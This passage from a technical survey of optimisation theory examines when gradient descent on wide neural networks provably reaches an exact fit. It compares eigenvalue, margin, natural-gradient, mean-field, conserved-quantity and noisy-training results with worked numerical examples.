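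With half of the labels corrupted, the test error was lowest after 100 epochs (passes through the data) and then rose as the network slowly fitted the weak directions of the nuisance space.

### A rate that does not depend on the sample size

In a fixed dimension, the rate derived from the smallest eigenvalue gets worse as the sample size n grows. Su and Yang (2019), in *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, divide K by n, which keeps its largest eigenvalue at constant order, and prove that the smallest eigenvalue then tends to zero as n grows, for any distribution of the inputs. For unit-length inputs, this also follows from the diagonal entries of K∞, which are all 1/2, so the smallest eigenvalue of K∞/n is at most 1/(2n). With the largest stable step size, the worst-case number of steps therefore grows at least in proportion to n.

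Su and Yang avoid this by making an assumption about the function that generates the labels. As n grows, the eigenvectors of K∞ approach the eigenfunctions of an integral operator that depends only on the input distribution. If the target function is a combination of finitely many of these eigenfunctions, the relevant eigenvalues do not change with n. For a two-layer ReLU network of width about n log n, they prove that

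‖r‖/√n ≤ (1 − 3μ/4)^N + C/(g√n)

for N up to order log n, where μ is the smallest eigenvalue involved, g is its gap to the next distinct eigenvalue and C depends only on the failure probability. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere and a network with biases, every polynomial satisfies the assumption.

Because of the second term, the theorem does not guarantee an exact fit. The typical error per example falls like 1/√n, but the bound on the norm of the whole residual stays constant. The term is also large in practice. With g = 0.01 and a success probability of 90%, n must exceed about 20 million before the term falls below 1, the largest label allowed. In an experiment with 1,000 examples and 2,000 hidden units, the networks learned linear functions faster than quadratic ones, as the theory predicts.

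Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, drop the assumption about the target. They prove that the part of the residual in the leading eigenfunctions shrinks to a chosen accuracy at a rate set by the smallest eigenvalue belonging to those eigenfunctions. The width they require depends on that eigenvalue, not on the smallest eigenvalue of the whole matrix. A fairly narrow network can therefore learn the low-degree part of a function on the sphere even if it is too narrow to fit the labels exactly.

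### Margins for classification

For classification with labels yᵢ = ±1, each prediction only needs to have the right sign. The usual loss is the logistic loss, the average of ln(1 + e^(−yᵢf(xᵢ))), which approaches zero only as the predictions grow without limit. Fitting the signs requires one direction in parameter space that moves every prediction towards its label, rather than control over all n directions of the residual.

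Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, use this for two-layer ReLU networks. Let Δ be a parameter change of length one such that

yᵢ(JΔ)ᵢ ≥ γ for every i.

The largest possible γ is the margin. By duality, it equals the smallest length of Jᵀz over vectors z with entries qᵢyᵢ, where the weights qᵢ are nonnegative and add up to one. The smallest singular value is the smallest length of Jᵀz over all vectors z of length one. The margin therefore depends only on combinations of gradients whose coefficients match the labels in sign. Since the vectors z in the margin's definition have length at least 1/√n, the margin is at least σ_min/√n, and it can be far larger. Two identical inputs reduce the margin to zero if their labels are opposite, but not if they are equal. For the two nearly parallel gradients of the first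 section, the margin is 0.998 with equal labels and 0.071 with opposite ones.

Ji and Telgarsky define γ in the limit of infinite width and also limit how much any single unit contributes to Δ. For a target loss ε and failure probability 3δ, their theorem requires

m ≥ 65,536 (√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε))² / γ⁸.

The sample size enters only through a logarithm. Moving a distance of about ln(1/ε)/γ along Δ makes the loss small on every example, once the movement has overcome the initial predictions. The proof also requires each example's gradient to be stable only along this movement. We can check this one example at a time, which adds a factor of log n, whereas a proof based on σ_min must bound the change in all combinations of gradients together.

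With γ = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives 8.7 × 10¹⁴ hidden units for 10,000 examples and 1.05 × 10¹⁵ for ten million. The width now barely depends on n, but the factor 1/γ⁸ still makes it far too large to be practical.

The margin γ also depends on the labels. Ji and Telgarsky study a distribution on up to 2^d points in which two of the d input coordinates determine the label and the others are noise. Here γ is at least 1/(60d), which is of order 1/log n if the training set contains all the points. For random labels on any inputs, they prove that γ is at most 1/√(20n) with probability 0.9, so the factor 1/γ⁸ is at least 160,000n⁴. For arbitrary labels, their argument guarantees only that γ is at least λ/n, which leads to a width of order (n/λ)⁸, worse than the n⁶/λ⁴ of Du and colleagues.

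With a margin in place of σ_min, convergence is also no longer exponential. When the loss ℓ is small, the gradient in the linearised model has length at least about γℓ, so gradient flow reduces ℓ at a rate of about γ²ℓ², and ℓ decreases like 1/(γ²t). The number of steps in the theorem is therefore proportional to 1/ε, and the required width increases as ε falls. A misclassified example has a loss of at least ln 2, so all training examples are classified correctly once the average loss is below (ln 2)/n. This takes on the order of n/γ² steps, up to logarithmic factors.

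Training in this setting does not fit numerical labels exactly, and Ji and Telgarsky leave regression as an open problem. Results for other losses can still depend on the smallest eigenvalue of K. *A Framework for Overparameterized Learning* (2022) proves convergence to an interpolating solution for any loss that satisfies smoothness conditions and a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality as a function of the predictions, but it assumes that this eigenvalue is bounded below at initialisation. The logistic loss violates the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality because its squared slope becomes much smaller than the loss.

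### Natural gradient and Gauss–Newton steps

One can also keep the squared error and change the optimiser. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which for squared error is JᵀJ/n. When p exceeds n this matrix has no inverse, and the pseudoinverse leads to the step

Δ = ηJᵀK⁻¹r.

This is a Newton step shortened by the factor η, like the steps of Polyak and Tremba in the second section. In a linear model it changes the residual from r to (1 − η)r, and a single step with η = 1 gives the same exact fit as gradient descent.

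Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, prove that for nonlinear models the squared residual after N steps is at most (1 − η)^N r₀². Neither σ_min nor the sample size appears in the rate. They do require σ₀ to be positive, and J must change by at most Cσ₀/3 within a distance of 3r₀/σ₀ from the start, for some C below 1/2. If J has Lipschitz constant L, the second requirement holds when

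L·r₀/σ₀² ≤ C/9.

The ratio from the earlier sections appears again, with a stricter constant because the theorem allows steps as large as (1 − 2C)/(1 + C)².

For infinitely small steps, even the constant is the same as for gradient flow. The residual norm then falls at the rate ‖r‖ and the parameters move at a speed of at most ‖r‖/σ_min, so each unit of path removes at least σ_min from the residual norm, as in the second section. This gives the same parabola, so L·r₀ < σ₀²/2 is again enough for convergence. The method changes the training time but not the bound on how far the parameters may have to move.

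For the two-layer ReLU network with standard normal initial weights, the proof by Zhang and colleagues requires a width of order n⁴/(λ⁴δ³). The power of n is lower than in the proof by Du and colleagues, but the dependence on λ is the same. Zhang and colleagues also analyse K-FAC, a method that takes less computation and approximates the Fisher matrix by products of small matrices. Its convergence rate depends on the condition number of XᵀX, where X is the matrix of inputs. For random inputs with n = 100d, this condition number is only about 1.5.

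The Gauss–Newton method uses the same step with η = 1. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Gram-Gauss-Newton Method*, prove quadratic convergence for sufficiently wide two-layer networks with a smooth activation. Their method inverts only the n-by-n matrix K, or a smaller matrix if each step uses a batch of examples. The smallest eigenvalue of a batch's matrix is never below that of the full K, and duplicate examples make a batch's matrix singular only if they fall into the same batch. In experiments on two regression tasks with networks of ordinary width, such as ResNet-32, the method converged faster than stochastic gradient descent.

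A tiny σ_min can still do more harm in Gauss–Newton than in gradient descent, because a full step corrects the errors in the weak directions at once, whereas gradient descent barely moves in those directions at first. For the two nearly parallel gradients with opposite errors, the first Gauss–Newton step has length 14.1, and J may change a lot over that distance.

Cai and colleagues also use a damped version, which in its simplest form replaces K⁻¹ with (K + μI)⁻¹, where μ > 0. This step is defined even if σ_min is zero. In a linear model, it multiplies the residual component in the i-th direction by μ/(σᵢ² + μ), so convergence is again slow in directions where σᵢ² is much smaller than μ. A component with σᵢ² = μ halves at each step, but one with σᵢ² = μ/100 shrinks by only about 1%.

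### The case for covering all labels

Cao and colleagues divide the results for wide networks into two families. Some place no condition on the target function and require a width that depends on the smallest eigenvalue. Others need less width but assume that the target has a bounded norm, the large-sample counterpart of √(yᵀK⁻¹y). This assumption excludes random labels, although the theory was meant to explain why large networks fit them exactly. For the 10,000 random inputs at the start of this section, the distance for random labels is at least 60% of the worst case, so r₀/σ_min estimates it fairly accurately.

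A label vector that is hard to fit can differ from an easy one in a single label. In the linearised model, changing the label of example i from 1 to −1 moves the end point of training by 2√((K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ), which is 2 divided by the distance from gradient i to the span of the other gradients. The diagonal entries of K⁻¹ average at least 1/(nσ_min²), so for at least one example a wrong label moves the end point by at least 2/(√n σ_min). This distance is large if σ_min is extremely small, even when all the other labels are easy to fit.

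A condition on the initial residual alone would also be hard to use in a nonlinear model, because part of the residual can shift into the weak directions as J changes. Stopping early limits this shift, and exact duplicates prevent it in one direction. Otherwise, a proof of an exact fit under squared error must control every direction the residual might enter. Arora and colleagues therefore need λ in their theorem's width requirement, even though their formula for the loss uses the actual labels.

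Finally, σ₀ depends only on the inputs and the initial parameters, so one can compute it before collecting labels, and the resulting guarantee remains valid if the labels later change. A margin or a value of yᵀK⁻¹y would have to be recomputed.

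## Training in which the Jacobian changes substantially, since 2018

A guarantee based on σ₀ relies on J staying close to its initial value until training reaches an exact fit. But if J barely changes, the gradients at θ₀ act as fixed features, and training only adjusts their weights. People use neural networks largely because they can learn features suited to the data, so the condition may hold only where a network does little of this learning. Chizat and colleagues tested this objection in the 2019 version of their paper.

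### Lazy and ordinary training compared

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR10 with its output multiplied by α. They subtracted the network's initial output from its output and divided the squared error by α². Ordinary training corresponds to α = 1. As α rose to ten million, accuracy fell and then levelled off.

In a second experiment, they tried to make the lazy regime as strong as possible. They gave VGG-11 eight times as many channels per layer and ResNet-18 seven times as many, and trained both with cross-entropy loss. With α = 10⁷, every ReLU unit was active on the same test images after training as before, which indicates that the networks behaved like their linear approximations.

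| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-18, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The linearised networks also had lower test accuracy than two older linear methods with fixed image features, which had reached 82.3% and 84.2%. Chizat and colleagues mention one linearised network, with a specially designed architecture, that reached 77.4%.

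The low training accuracy is surprising, because a linear model with far more parameters than examples should fit them all. Chizat and colleagues traced it to the singular values of J. For 500 images and ten outputs per image, K has 5,000 eigenvalues. The ten largest were about ten times larger than the rest, which decreased roughly like 1/i, where i is the eigenvalue's position in descending order. By this estimate, the smallest eigenvalue is a few thousand times smaller than the largest. Random pixels gave a similar pattern, so the poor conditioning seems to come from the architecture rather than the photographs.

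For a smooth model with positive σ₀, the sufficient condition holds when α is large enough. In this experiment, the guarantee would at best cover the networks that fitted their training data worst in the time available. The ordinary networks fitted almost all of theirs, although no guarantee covered them.

The comparison mixes two effects, slow training and unsuitable features. Chizat and colleagues separated them in a smaller experiment, in which they generated labels with a two-layer ReLU network with three hidden units and trained a second, larger network on them. In two dimensions, with 15 training inputs and 20 hidden units, training loss fell almost to zero from both small and large initial weights. The hidden units turned towards the three directions that had generated the labels when the initial weights were small, but hardly moved when they were large. In 100 dimensions, with 1,000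 training inputs and 50 hidden units, the test loss rose with the size of the initial weights until it matched that of the linearised model. Stopping earlier did not explain the difference in test loss.

### The mean-field limit

Width alone does not make a network lazy. For a two-layer network with output factor a, Chizat and colleagues show that their criterion for laziness is at most of order

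1/√m + 1/(ma).

The bound vanishes as the width m grows if the scaling factor is a = 1/√m, but stays of constant order if a = 1/m. In experiments that trained networks of increasing width on labels from a network with three hidden units, the test loss grew with width for a = 1/√m and stayed close to zero for a = 1/m. The infinite-width limit with a = 1/m is called the mean-field limit.

We can apply the estimates of the fourth section to it. They concern the network (α/√m) Σⱼ bⱼ φ(wⱼ · x), with normal inputs and paired initial weight vectors of length one, and they put the ratio L·r₀/σ₀² at about n/(α√(md)). The mean-field factor corresponds to α = α₀/√m with a constant α₀, so the ratio becomes

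n/(α₀√d).

The width m cancels out of the ratio. With n = 10,000, d = 100 and α₀ = 1, the ratio is about 1,000, up to constants, so increasing the width cannot bring it below 1/4.

The weights also have to move far. If the slope of φ is at most one, the norm of J is at most α‖X‖ for any weights, so the weights must move at least ‖y‖/(α‖X‖) to change the predictions by ‖y‖. The initial weights have norm √m, so the relative movement is at least ‖y‖/(α₀‖X‖). In the example, ‖y‖ is about 100 and ‖X‖ about 110, so an exact fit requires the weights to move by at least about 90% of their initial norm at any width. With α = 1, the lower bound on relative movement falls like 1/√m.

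The movement would not vanish even if training never reached an exact fit. In the unit of time for which the limit exists, and with the loss averaged over the examples, the relative speed of the weights at the start is at least of order √(d/n), or 0.1 in the example. This follows from the lower bound on σ₀, since the speed is ‖Jᵀr‖. The theorem behind the upper estimate 2r₀/σ₀ does not apply, because its condition fails. The formula would give a relative movement of order √(n/d), or 10 in the example.

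In the mean-field limit, one can describe the network by the distribution of its weight vectors, which evolves according to a partial differential equation. The suitably scaled K is an average over this distribution, so it changes when the distribution does. Convergence arguments then use the spread of the weights in place of σ_min. Suppose training has stopped and both layers are trainable. Then the function

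ψ(w) = Σᵢ rᵢ φ(w · xᵢ)

must be zero at every weight vector in the distribution. If these vectors fill an open region and φ is analytic, ψ is zero everywhere. If the n functions φ(w · xᵢ) are also linearly independent, all the residuals must be zero.

The difficulty is showing that the weights stay spread out. As Chizat and colleagues recall, Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that such flows reach a global optimum in the infinite limit if the initial weights are diverse enough. Tsipory and colleagues note that results for finite mean-field networks are still limited, typically need restrictive assumptions, and mostly concern networks with two or three layers.

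### Two starting points with nearly the same ratio

As shown in the second section, a model can violate the sufficient condition and still train successfully. One example is the model f(θ) = θ₁θ₂ with label 1 from the fourth section. Its σ_min is the length of θ, and its Jacobian has Lipschitz constant L = 1.

| Start | L·r₀/σ₀² | σ_min² at the start | Lowest σ_min² | Final residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
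| (1, −1) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −0.9) | 1.05 | 1.81 | 0.19 | 0 |

Both starting points violate the condition, which requires a ratio of at most 1/2. Gradient flow from (1, −1) follows a straight line to the origin, where the gradient is zero. The point (1, −0.9) has a higher ratio, but gradient flow from it passes the origin at a distance of 0.44 and ends near (1.05, 0.95) with an exact fit. The gradient of f turns by 84 degrees along the way.

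Gradient flow keeps θ₁² − θ₂² constant in this model, and σ_min² = θ₁² + θ₂² is at least |θ₁² − θ₂²|. This lower bound is 0.19 for the successful start and zero for the other. One can compute it before training, and it holds along the whole path even though J changes almost completely.

### Bounds over a region

Liu and colleagues also do not require a fixed kernel for convergence. Their condition is that σ_min² stays above some μ > 0 throughout a region large enough to contain the training path. They expect such a bound to hold over most of the parameter space when p exceeds n, because the points where J loses rank typically form a set of dimension only n − 1. In the example above, this set is a single point, the origin, but every path that starts on the line θ₂ = −θ₁ still ends there.

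A simple case in which J changes but the bound still holds is a wide network with a smooth increasing function Φ applied to its output. Φ multiplies row i of J by its slope at the i-th prediction. Liu and colleagues show that if the slope is always at least s, σ_min² is at least s² times its value without Φ. If the slope ranges from 1/2 to 2, a row can become four times longer or shorter during training, however wide the network is.

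But to establish the bound for the network inside Φ, they again rely on the Jacobian at initialisation. The second derivative of a wide network with a linear output is of order 1/√m, so σ_min² changes by at most that order within a ball of fixed radius. The hidden layers still learn very little. They show that convergence does not need a constant kernel, but they do not answer the objection about feature learning.

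Chatterjee's local criterion from the second section, which requires a lower bound on ‖∇F‖²/F in a ball around the initialisation, gives a convergence result for feedforward networks of fixed width. The result requires smooth, strictly increasing activations and linearly independent inputs, so n is at most d. The proof assumes that training starts with zero weights in the first layer and large weights in the later ones. Like the similar initialisation of Nguyen and Mondelli in the sixth section, this has much the same effect as a large output scale α. With one hidden layer and φ(0) = 0, the relative change in J tends to zero as the output weights grow, so at least in this case the guarantee still relies on the lazy regime, even though it doesn't require large width.

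In 2023 researchers proposed asymmetrical node scaling, which gives the hidden units of a two-layer network unequal output factors. A simplified version shows how convergence can be guaranteed while features change. Let m ordinary units have the factor 1/√(2m), and add ten heavy units with the factor 1/√20. K is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, one per unit. The ordinary units contribute about K∞/2, and they move so little in a wide network that this part stays well conditioned. However far the heavy units move, they cannot bring the smallest eigenvalue of K below that of the ordinary part. Their speed does not depend on m, so they can move a substantial distance at any width. The proof thus bounds σ_min from below throughout training using only the parameters that hardly change. It does not show whether the heavy units find useful features.

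MacDonald, Valmadre and colleagues (2022), in *On skip connections and normalisation layers in deep optimisation*, rely on the architecture instead. Each layer of a residual network adds a correction to its input. If the derivative of this correction with respect to the input has norm at most c < 1, the derivative of the whole layer has smallest singular value at least 1 − c, so no layer can cancel the gradients from the layers above. They prove that, with suitably normalised weights and linearly independent inputs, σ_min is positive at every θ and gradient descent with small enough steps converges to a global optimum from any starting point.

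The parameters may move arbitrarily far during training, and σ_min may tend to zero. If μ_t is a suitable multiple of σ_min² at step t, each step multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − μ_t. The product of these factors tends to zero if the sum of the μ_t is infinite, which is true if μ_t falls like 1/t but not if it falls like 1/t². For cross-entropy, μ_t has no positive lower bound in general, and most of the new work in the proof is showing that it falls slowly enough. MacDonald and colleagues acknowledge that practical data sets such as MNIST and CIFAR have more examples than input dimensions, so their inputs cannot be linearly independent.

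### Conserved quantities in linear networks

The conserved quantity in the example f = θ₁θ₂ has a counterpart for larger networks. Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, study networks without a nonlinearity,

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ vⱼ (uⱼ · x),

where unit j has a vector of incoming weights uⱼ and a vector of outgoing weights vⱼ. The output is linear in x, but not in the parameters. The factor 1/m is that of the mean-field limit, so J changes substantially even in very wide networks.

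Let S be the matrix that the network applies to x, and E the gradient of the loss with respect to S. Let A be the average of uⱼuⱼᵀ and B the average of vⱼvⱼᵀ. With time measured in units suited to the width, gradient flow gives

dS/dt = −(EA + BE).

The loss therefore falls at a rate of at least the sum of the smallest eigenvalues of A and B, times the squared norm of E. Training could slow down only if both matrices became nearly singular in some direction.

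To rule this out, Zhang and Peyré combine uⱼ and vⱼ into one vector and consider the average Σ of its outer products, which contains A and B as diagonal blocks. Let D be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 for incoming weights and −1 for outgoing weights. During training, Σ changes from Σ₀ to ΦΣ₀Φᵀ for some matrix Φ that satisfies ΦDΦᵀ = D. Consequently

Σ − aD = Φ(Σ₀ − aD)Φᵀ,

and if Σ₀ − aD has no negative eigenvalues, neither does Σ − aD at any later time. Its upper block is A minus a times the identity, so no eigenvalue of A ever falls below a. The same argument with Σ₀ + aD gives a bound for B.

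The support gap g is the sum of the largest possible values of a in the two cases. Zhang and Peyré prove that if the loss, as a function of S, is smooth and satisfies Polyak's inequality with constant κ, then its excess over its minimum decreases at least as fast as e^(−2κgt). For a single unit with scalar weights, g is |u² − v²|, as in the example. Adding a second unit with weights (1, 1) removes the trap at (1, −1), because Σ₀ is then the identity and g = 2.

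The product κg replaces σ₀², where the data determine κ and the initial weights determine g. With one output, mK − gXXᵀ has no negative eigenvalues during training, which bounds σ_min from below whenever the inputs are linearly independent. If n exceeds d, σ_min is zero, but the loss still converges exponentially to the lowest value a linear function can reach.

The theorem does not hold without the gap. If every unit has zero weight on the second input and the second output, and the target connects exactly these two, the gradient is zero and training never starts. Random initial weights avoid this problem at moderate width. A width of order (r + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough to keep g within a factor 1 − ε of its infinite-width value, where r is the rank of the infinite-width covariance and δ is the failure probability. This bound does not include the number of examples. However, the proof depends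 on the exact conservation law of linear networks, which cannot learn nonlinear features.

### Noise that preserves the eigenvalue bound

Tsipory and colleagues treat deep nonlinear networks and let the parameters move away from θ₀ without limit. They add noise and weight decay to gradient flow:

dθ = −∇ℓ dt − (1/β) Λθ dt + √(2/β) dW.

Here ℓ is ‖r‖²/(2n), W is a continuous random walk, and Λ is the diagonal matrix of inverse variances of the initial weights. The number β is the inverse temperature, so a small β means strong noise. This process is a form of Langevin dynamics.

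Without the loss term, the noise and the decay balance so that the weights keep their initial normal distribution. Each weight gradually becomes independent of its starting value, and the network ends up far from θ₀. But at any given time the network is still a random draw from the initial distribution, so if it is wide, its σ_min is very probably large. With the loss term, the stationary distribution has density proportional to e^(−βℓ) times the initial density.

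The main step limits how much more likely a rare event can become during training. Let B be an event such as "σ_min is too small", and let h be the density of θ at time t relative to the stationary distribution π. A random process cannot move a distribution further from its stationary distribution, which is a form of the second law of thermodynamics. In particular, the average of h^q under π never increases, for any q > 1. At the start h is proportional to e^(βℓ). Combining this with Hölder's inequality gives

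P_t(B) ≤ (E₀[e^((q−1)βℓ)])^(1/q) · P₀(B)^(1−1/q),

where P₀ and E₀ refer to the random initialisation. Tsipory and colleagues prove a version for any nonnegative quantity, with a slightly larger first factor.

The first factor stays bounded if q − 1 is of order 1/β. The exponent of P₀(B) is then also of order 1/β, which weakens the bound. With an exponent of 1/1,000, an event of initial probability 10⁻⁶ could have probability 0.99 later. To guarantee a later probability of at most 1%, the initial one must be at most 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. A failure probability that falls like 1/m is therefore useless here, so we need the exponentially small one from the sixth section. With it, m must exceed βn, up to logarithms and the dependence on λ₁, the eigenvalue that measures how well separated the inputs are.

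### The loss floor and the required width

Noise also prevents the loss from reaching zero. The gradient lowers the expected loss, and its squared norm is at least 2σ_min²ℓ/n. The noise raises the expected loss by an amount that includes trace(K)/(βn). These effects balance when ℓ is about trace(K)/(2βσ_min²). In a wide network with standard scaling, the trace is of order nm and σ_min² is of order mλ₁, so the loss levels off at a value of at least order n/(βλ₁). The full theorem also has terms from the curvature of the network and from weight decay, and these are larger in deep networks.

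Until then, the expected loss approaches the floor exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on β. Tsipory and colleagues contrast this with the usual analysis of Langevin dynamics, which first proves convergence to the stationary distribution and gives rates that worsen exponentially as β grows.

The table shows what is needed for an expected loss of order ε, omitting constants and logarithms. It treats λ₁ as a constant and assumes d is at most of order n^(3/2). "Kernel scaling" means factors of 1/√width.

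| Network | β | Width m | m for n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, standard scaling | n/ε | n²/ε | 10⁸ |
| Deep, standard scaling | n²/ε | n³/ε | 10¹¹ |
| Any depth, kernel scaling | n²/ε | n³/ε | 10¹¹ |

These widths are larger than the n^(5/3) and n² that earlier proofs require for noiseless training with standard scaling. The theorem does not require the parameters to stay near θ₀, but it does not show that smaller networks suffice.

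Tsipory and colleagues argue that β must be at least of order n in any such theorem that covers arbitrary labels. Under similar assumptions, Harel and colleagues had bounded the gap between test loss and training loss by about

√((βℓ₀ + log(n/δ))/(2n)),

where ℓ₀ is the average initial loss. With n = 10,000, β = 100, ℓ₀ = 1 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.075. If the labels are random signs, no model can have a test loss below 0.5, so the average training loss must stay above 0.42. Noise of this strength prevents the network from fitting random labels.

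Networks with one hidden layer can reach zero loss if one runs the noisy process until the expected loss is at most twice the floor, then switches off both noise and weight decay and continues with gradient flow. By Markov's inequality, the loss at the switch is at most k times the floor with probability at least 1 − 2/k. The inequality for rare events also extends the initial bounds on σ_min, σ_max and the output weights to the switch. One can then apply a single-point condition, as in the fourth section, to the parameters at the switch. In the present notation, it requires (L·r/σ_min²)(σ_max/σ_min) to be below a constant, where r is the norm of the remaining residual.

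With standard scaling and d well below √n, β of order n, m of order n² and k of order √n/d suffice, again up to logarithms. The failure probability then tends slowly to zero as n grows. For n = 10,000 and d = 10, k is about 10, and the guarantee may fail with probability about 20%, ignoring constants.

### Jacobian drift in the noisy experiments

The theorem allows J to change but does not show that it does. Tsipory and colleagues tested whether J changes using ten images of handwritten digits and a tanh network with 160,000 hidden units, a width that meets the theorem's requirement up to constants. They trained with β equal to 10n, 50n and 100n, and also without noise, using five random seeds for each setting.

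With noise, the cosine distance between J and its initial value grew substantially. The loss levelled off at values proportional to 1/β, as the theorem predicts. The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between hidden activations stayed well above zero and depended mainly on the sample of images. This matrix is the output layer's contribution to K, so the smallest eigenvalue of K was at least as large. In a network with three hidden layers of 10,000 units, J moved away from its initial value considerably faster.

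This drift is weak evidence of feature learning, because noise and weight decay would change J even without labels. Tsipory and colleagues also trained the linearised model with the same noise, and the cosine distance between the two models' parameters was only about 10⁻⁶, presumably because the shared noise caused most of the movement. When the noise was strong enough, the network reached a lower loss than the linearised model, so the change in J did affect the predictions. They could not extend the proof to the mean-field factor 1/m, for which features are known to change even at infinite width.

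### Where each result needs a bound

The convergence results differ in where σ_min has to be bounded below and in how one obtains that bound.

| Result | Where the bound must hold | Source of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Throughout a region containing the path | σ₀ and a small second derivative |
| Chatterjee | In a ball around the start, for ‖∇F‖²/F | Large weights in the later layers |
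| Asymmetrical node scaling | Along the path | Initial kernel of the ordinary units |
| MacDonald and colleagues | At every θ, but not uniformly | Architecture and independent inputs |
| Zhang and Peyré | Along the path, for A and B | Support gap at the start |
| Tsipory and colleagues, with noise | At each time, with high probability | Distribution of σ_min at initialisation |
| Tsipory and colleagues, noise switched off | At the switch | The same distribution |
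| Whittle and colleagues | Along the path and near all exact fits | Assumption |

Whittle and colleagues justify their assumption partly by continuity, since if σ_min is positive at θ₀, it is also positive in some neighbourhood of θ₀. But that neighbourhood may be much smaller than the distance the parameters travel, as the start (1, −1) shows, so the assumption needs separate evidence.

### Measurements during training

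To test it, Whittle and colleagues tracked the eigenvalues of K in networks with two hidden layers and between 64 and 16,384 units per layer. They scaled the weights and step sizes so that features would keep changing at large width. At every width the smallest eigenvalue stayed away from zero and grew during training until it levelled off. The largest eigenvalue remained bounded, and the loss fell steadily. A worst-case bound of the form σ₀ − Ls cannot account for an increase in σ_min. However, the training set had only 16 evenly spaced points on a line, with labels from a slightly noisy sine curve, and Whittle and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

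Larger experiments of this kind need a lot of hardware and time. Tsipory and colleagues needed five graphics processors for 20 hours for only ten images, mainly because they stored J. MacDonald and colleagues instead measured the derivatives of groups of layers with respect to their inputs, for 32 MNIST images. Adding skip connections, which pass a layer's input on unchanged, shifted the singular values of these derivatives upwards and made training faster. A related change to the skip connections of standard residual networks also sped up training on CIFAR and ImageNet. The derivatives are factors of J, but their singular values do not determine σ_min. MacDonald and colleagues also regard σ_min as a pessimistic guide to training speed.
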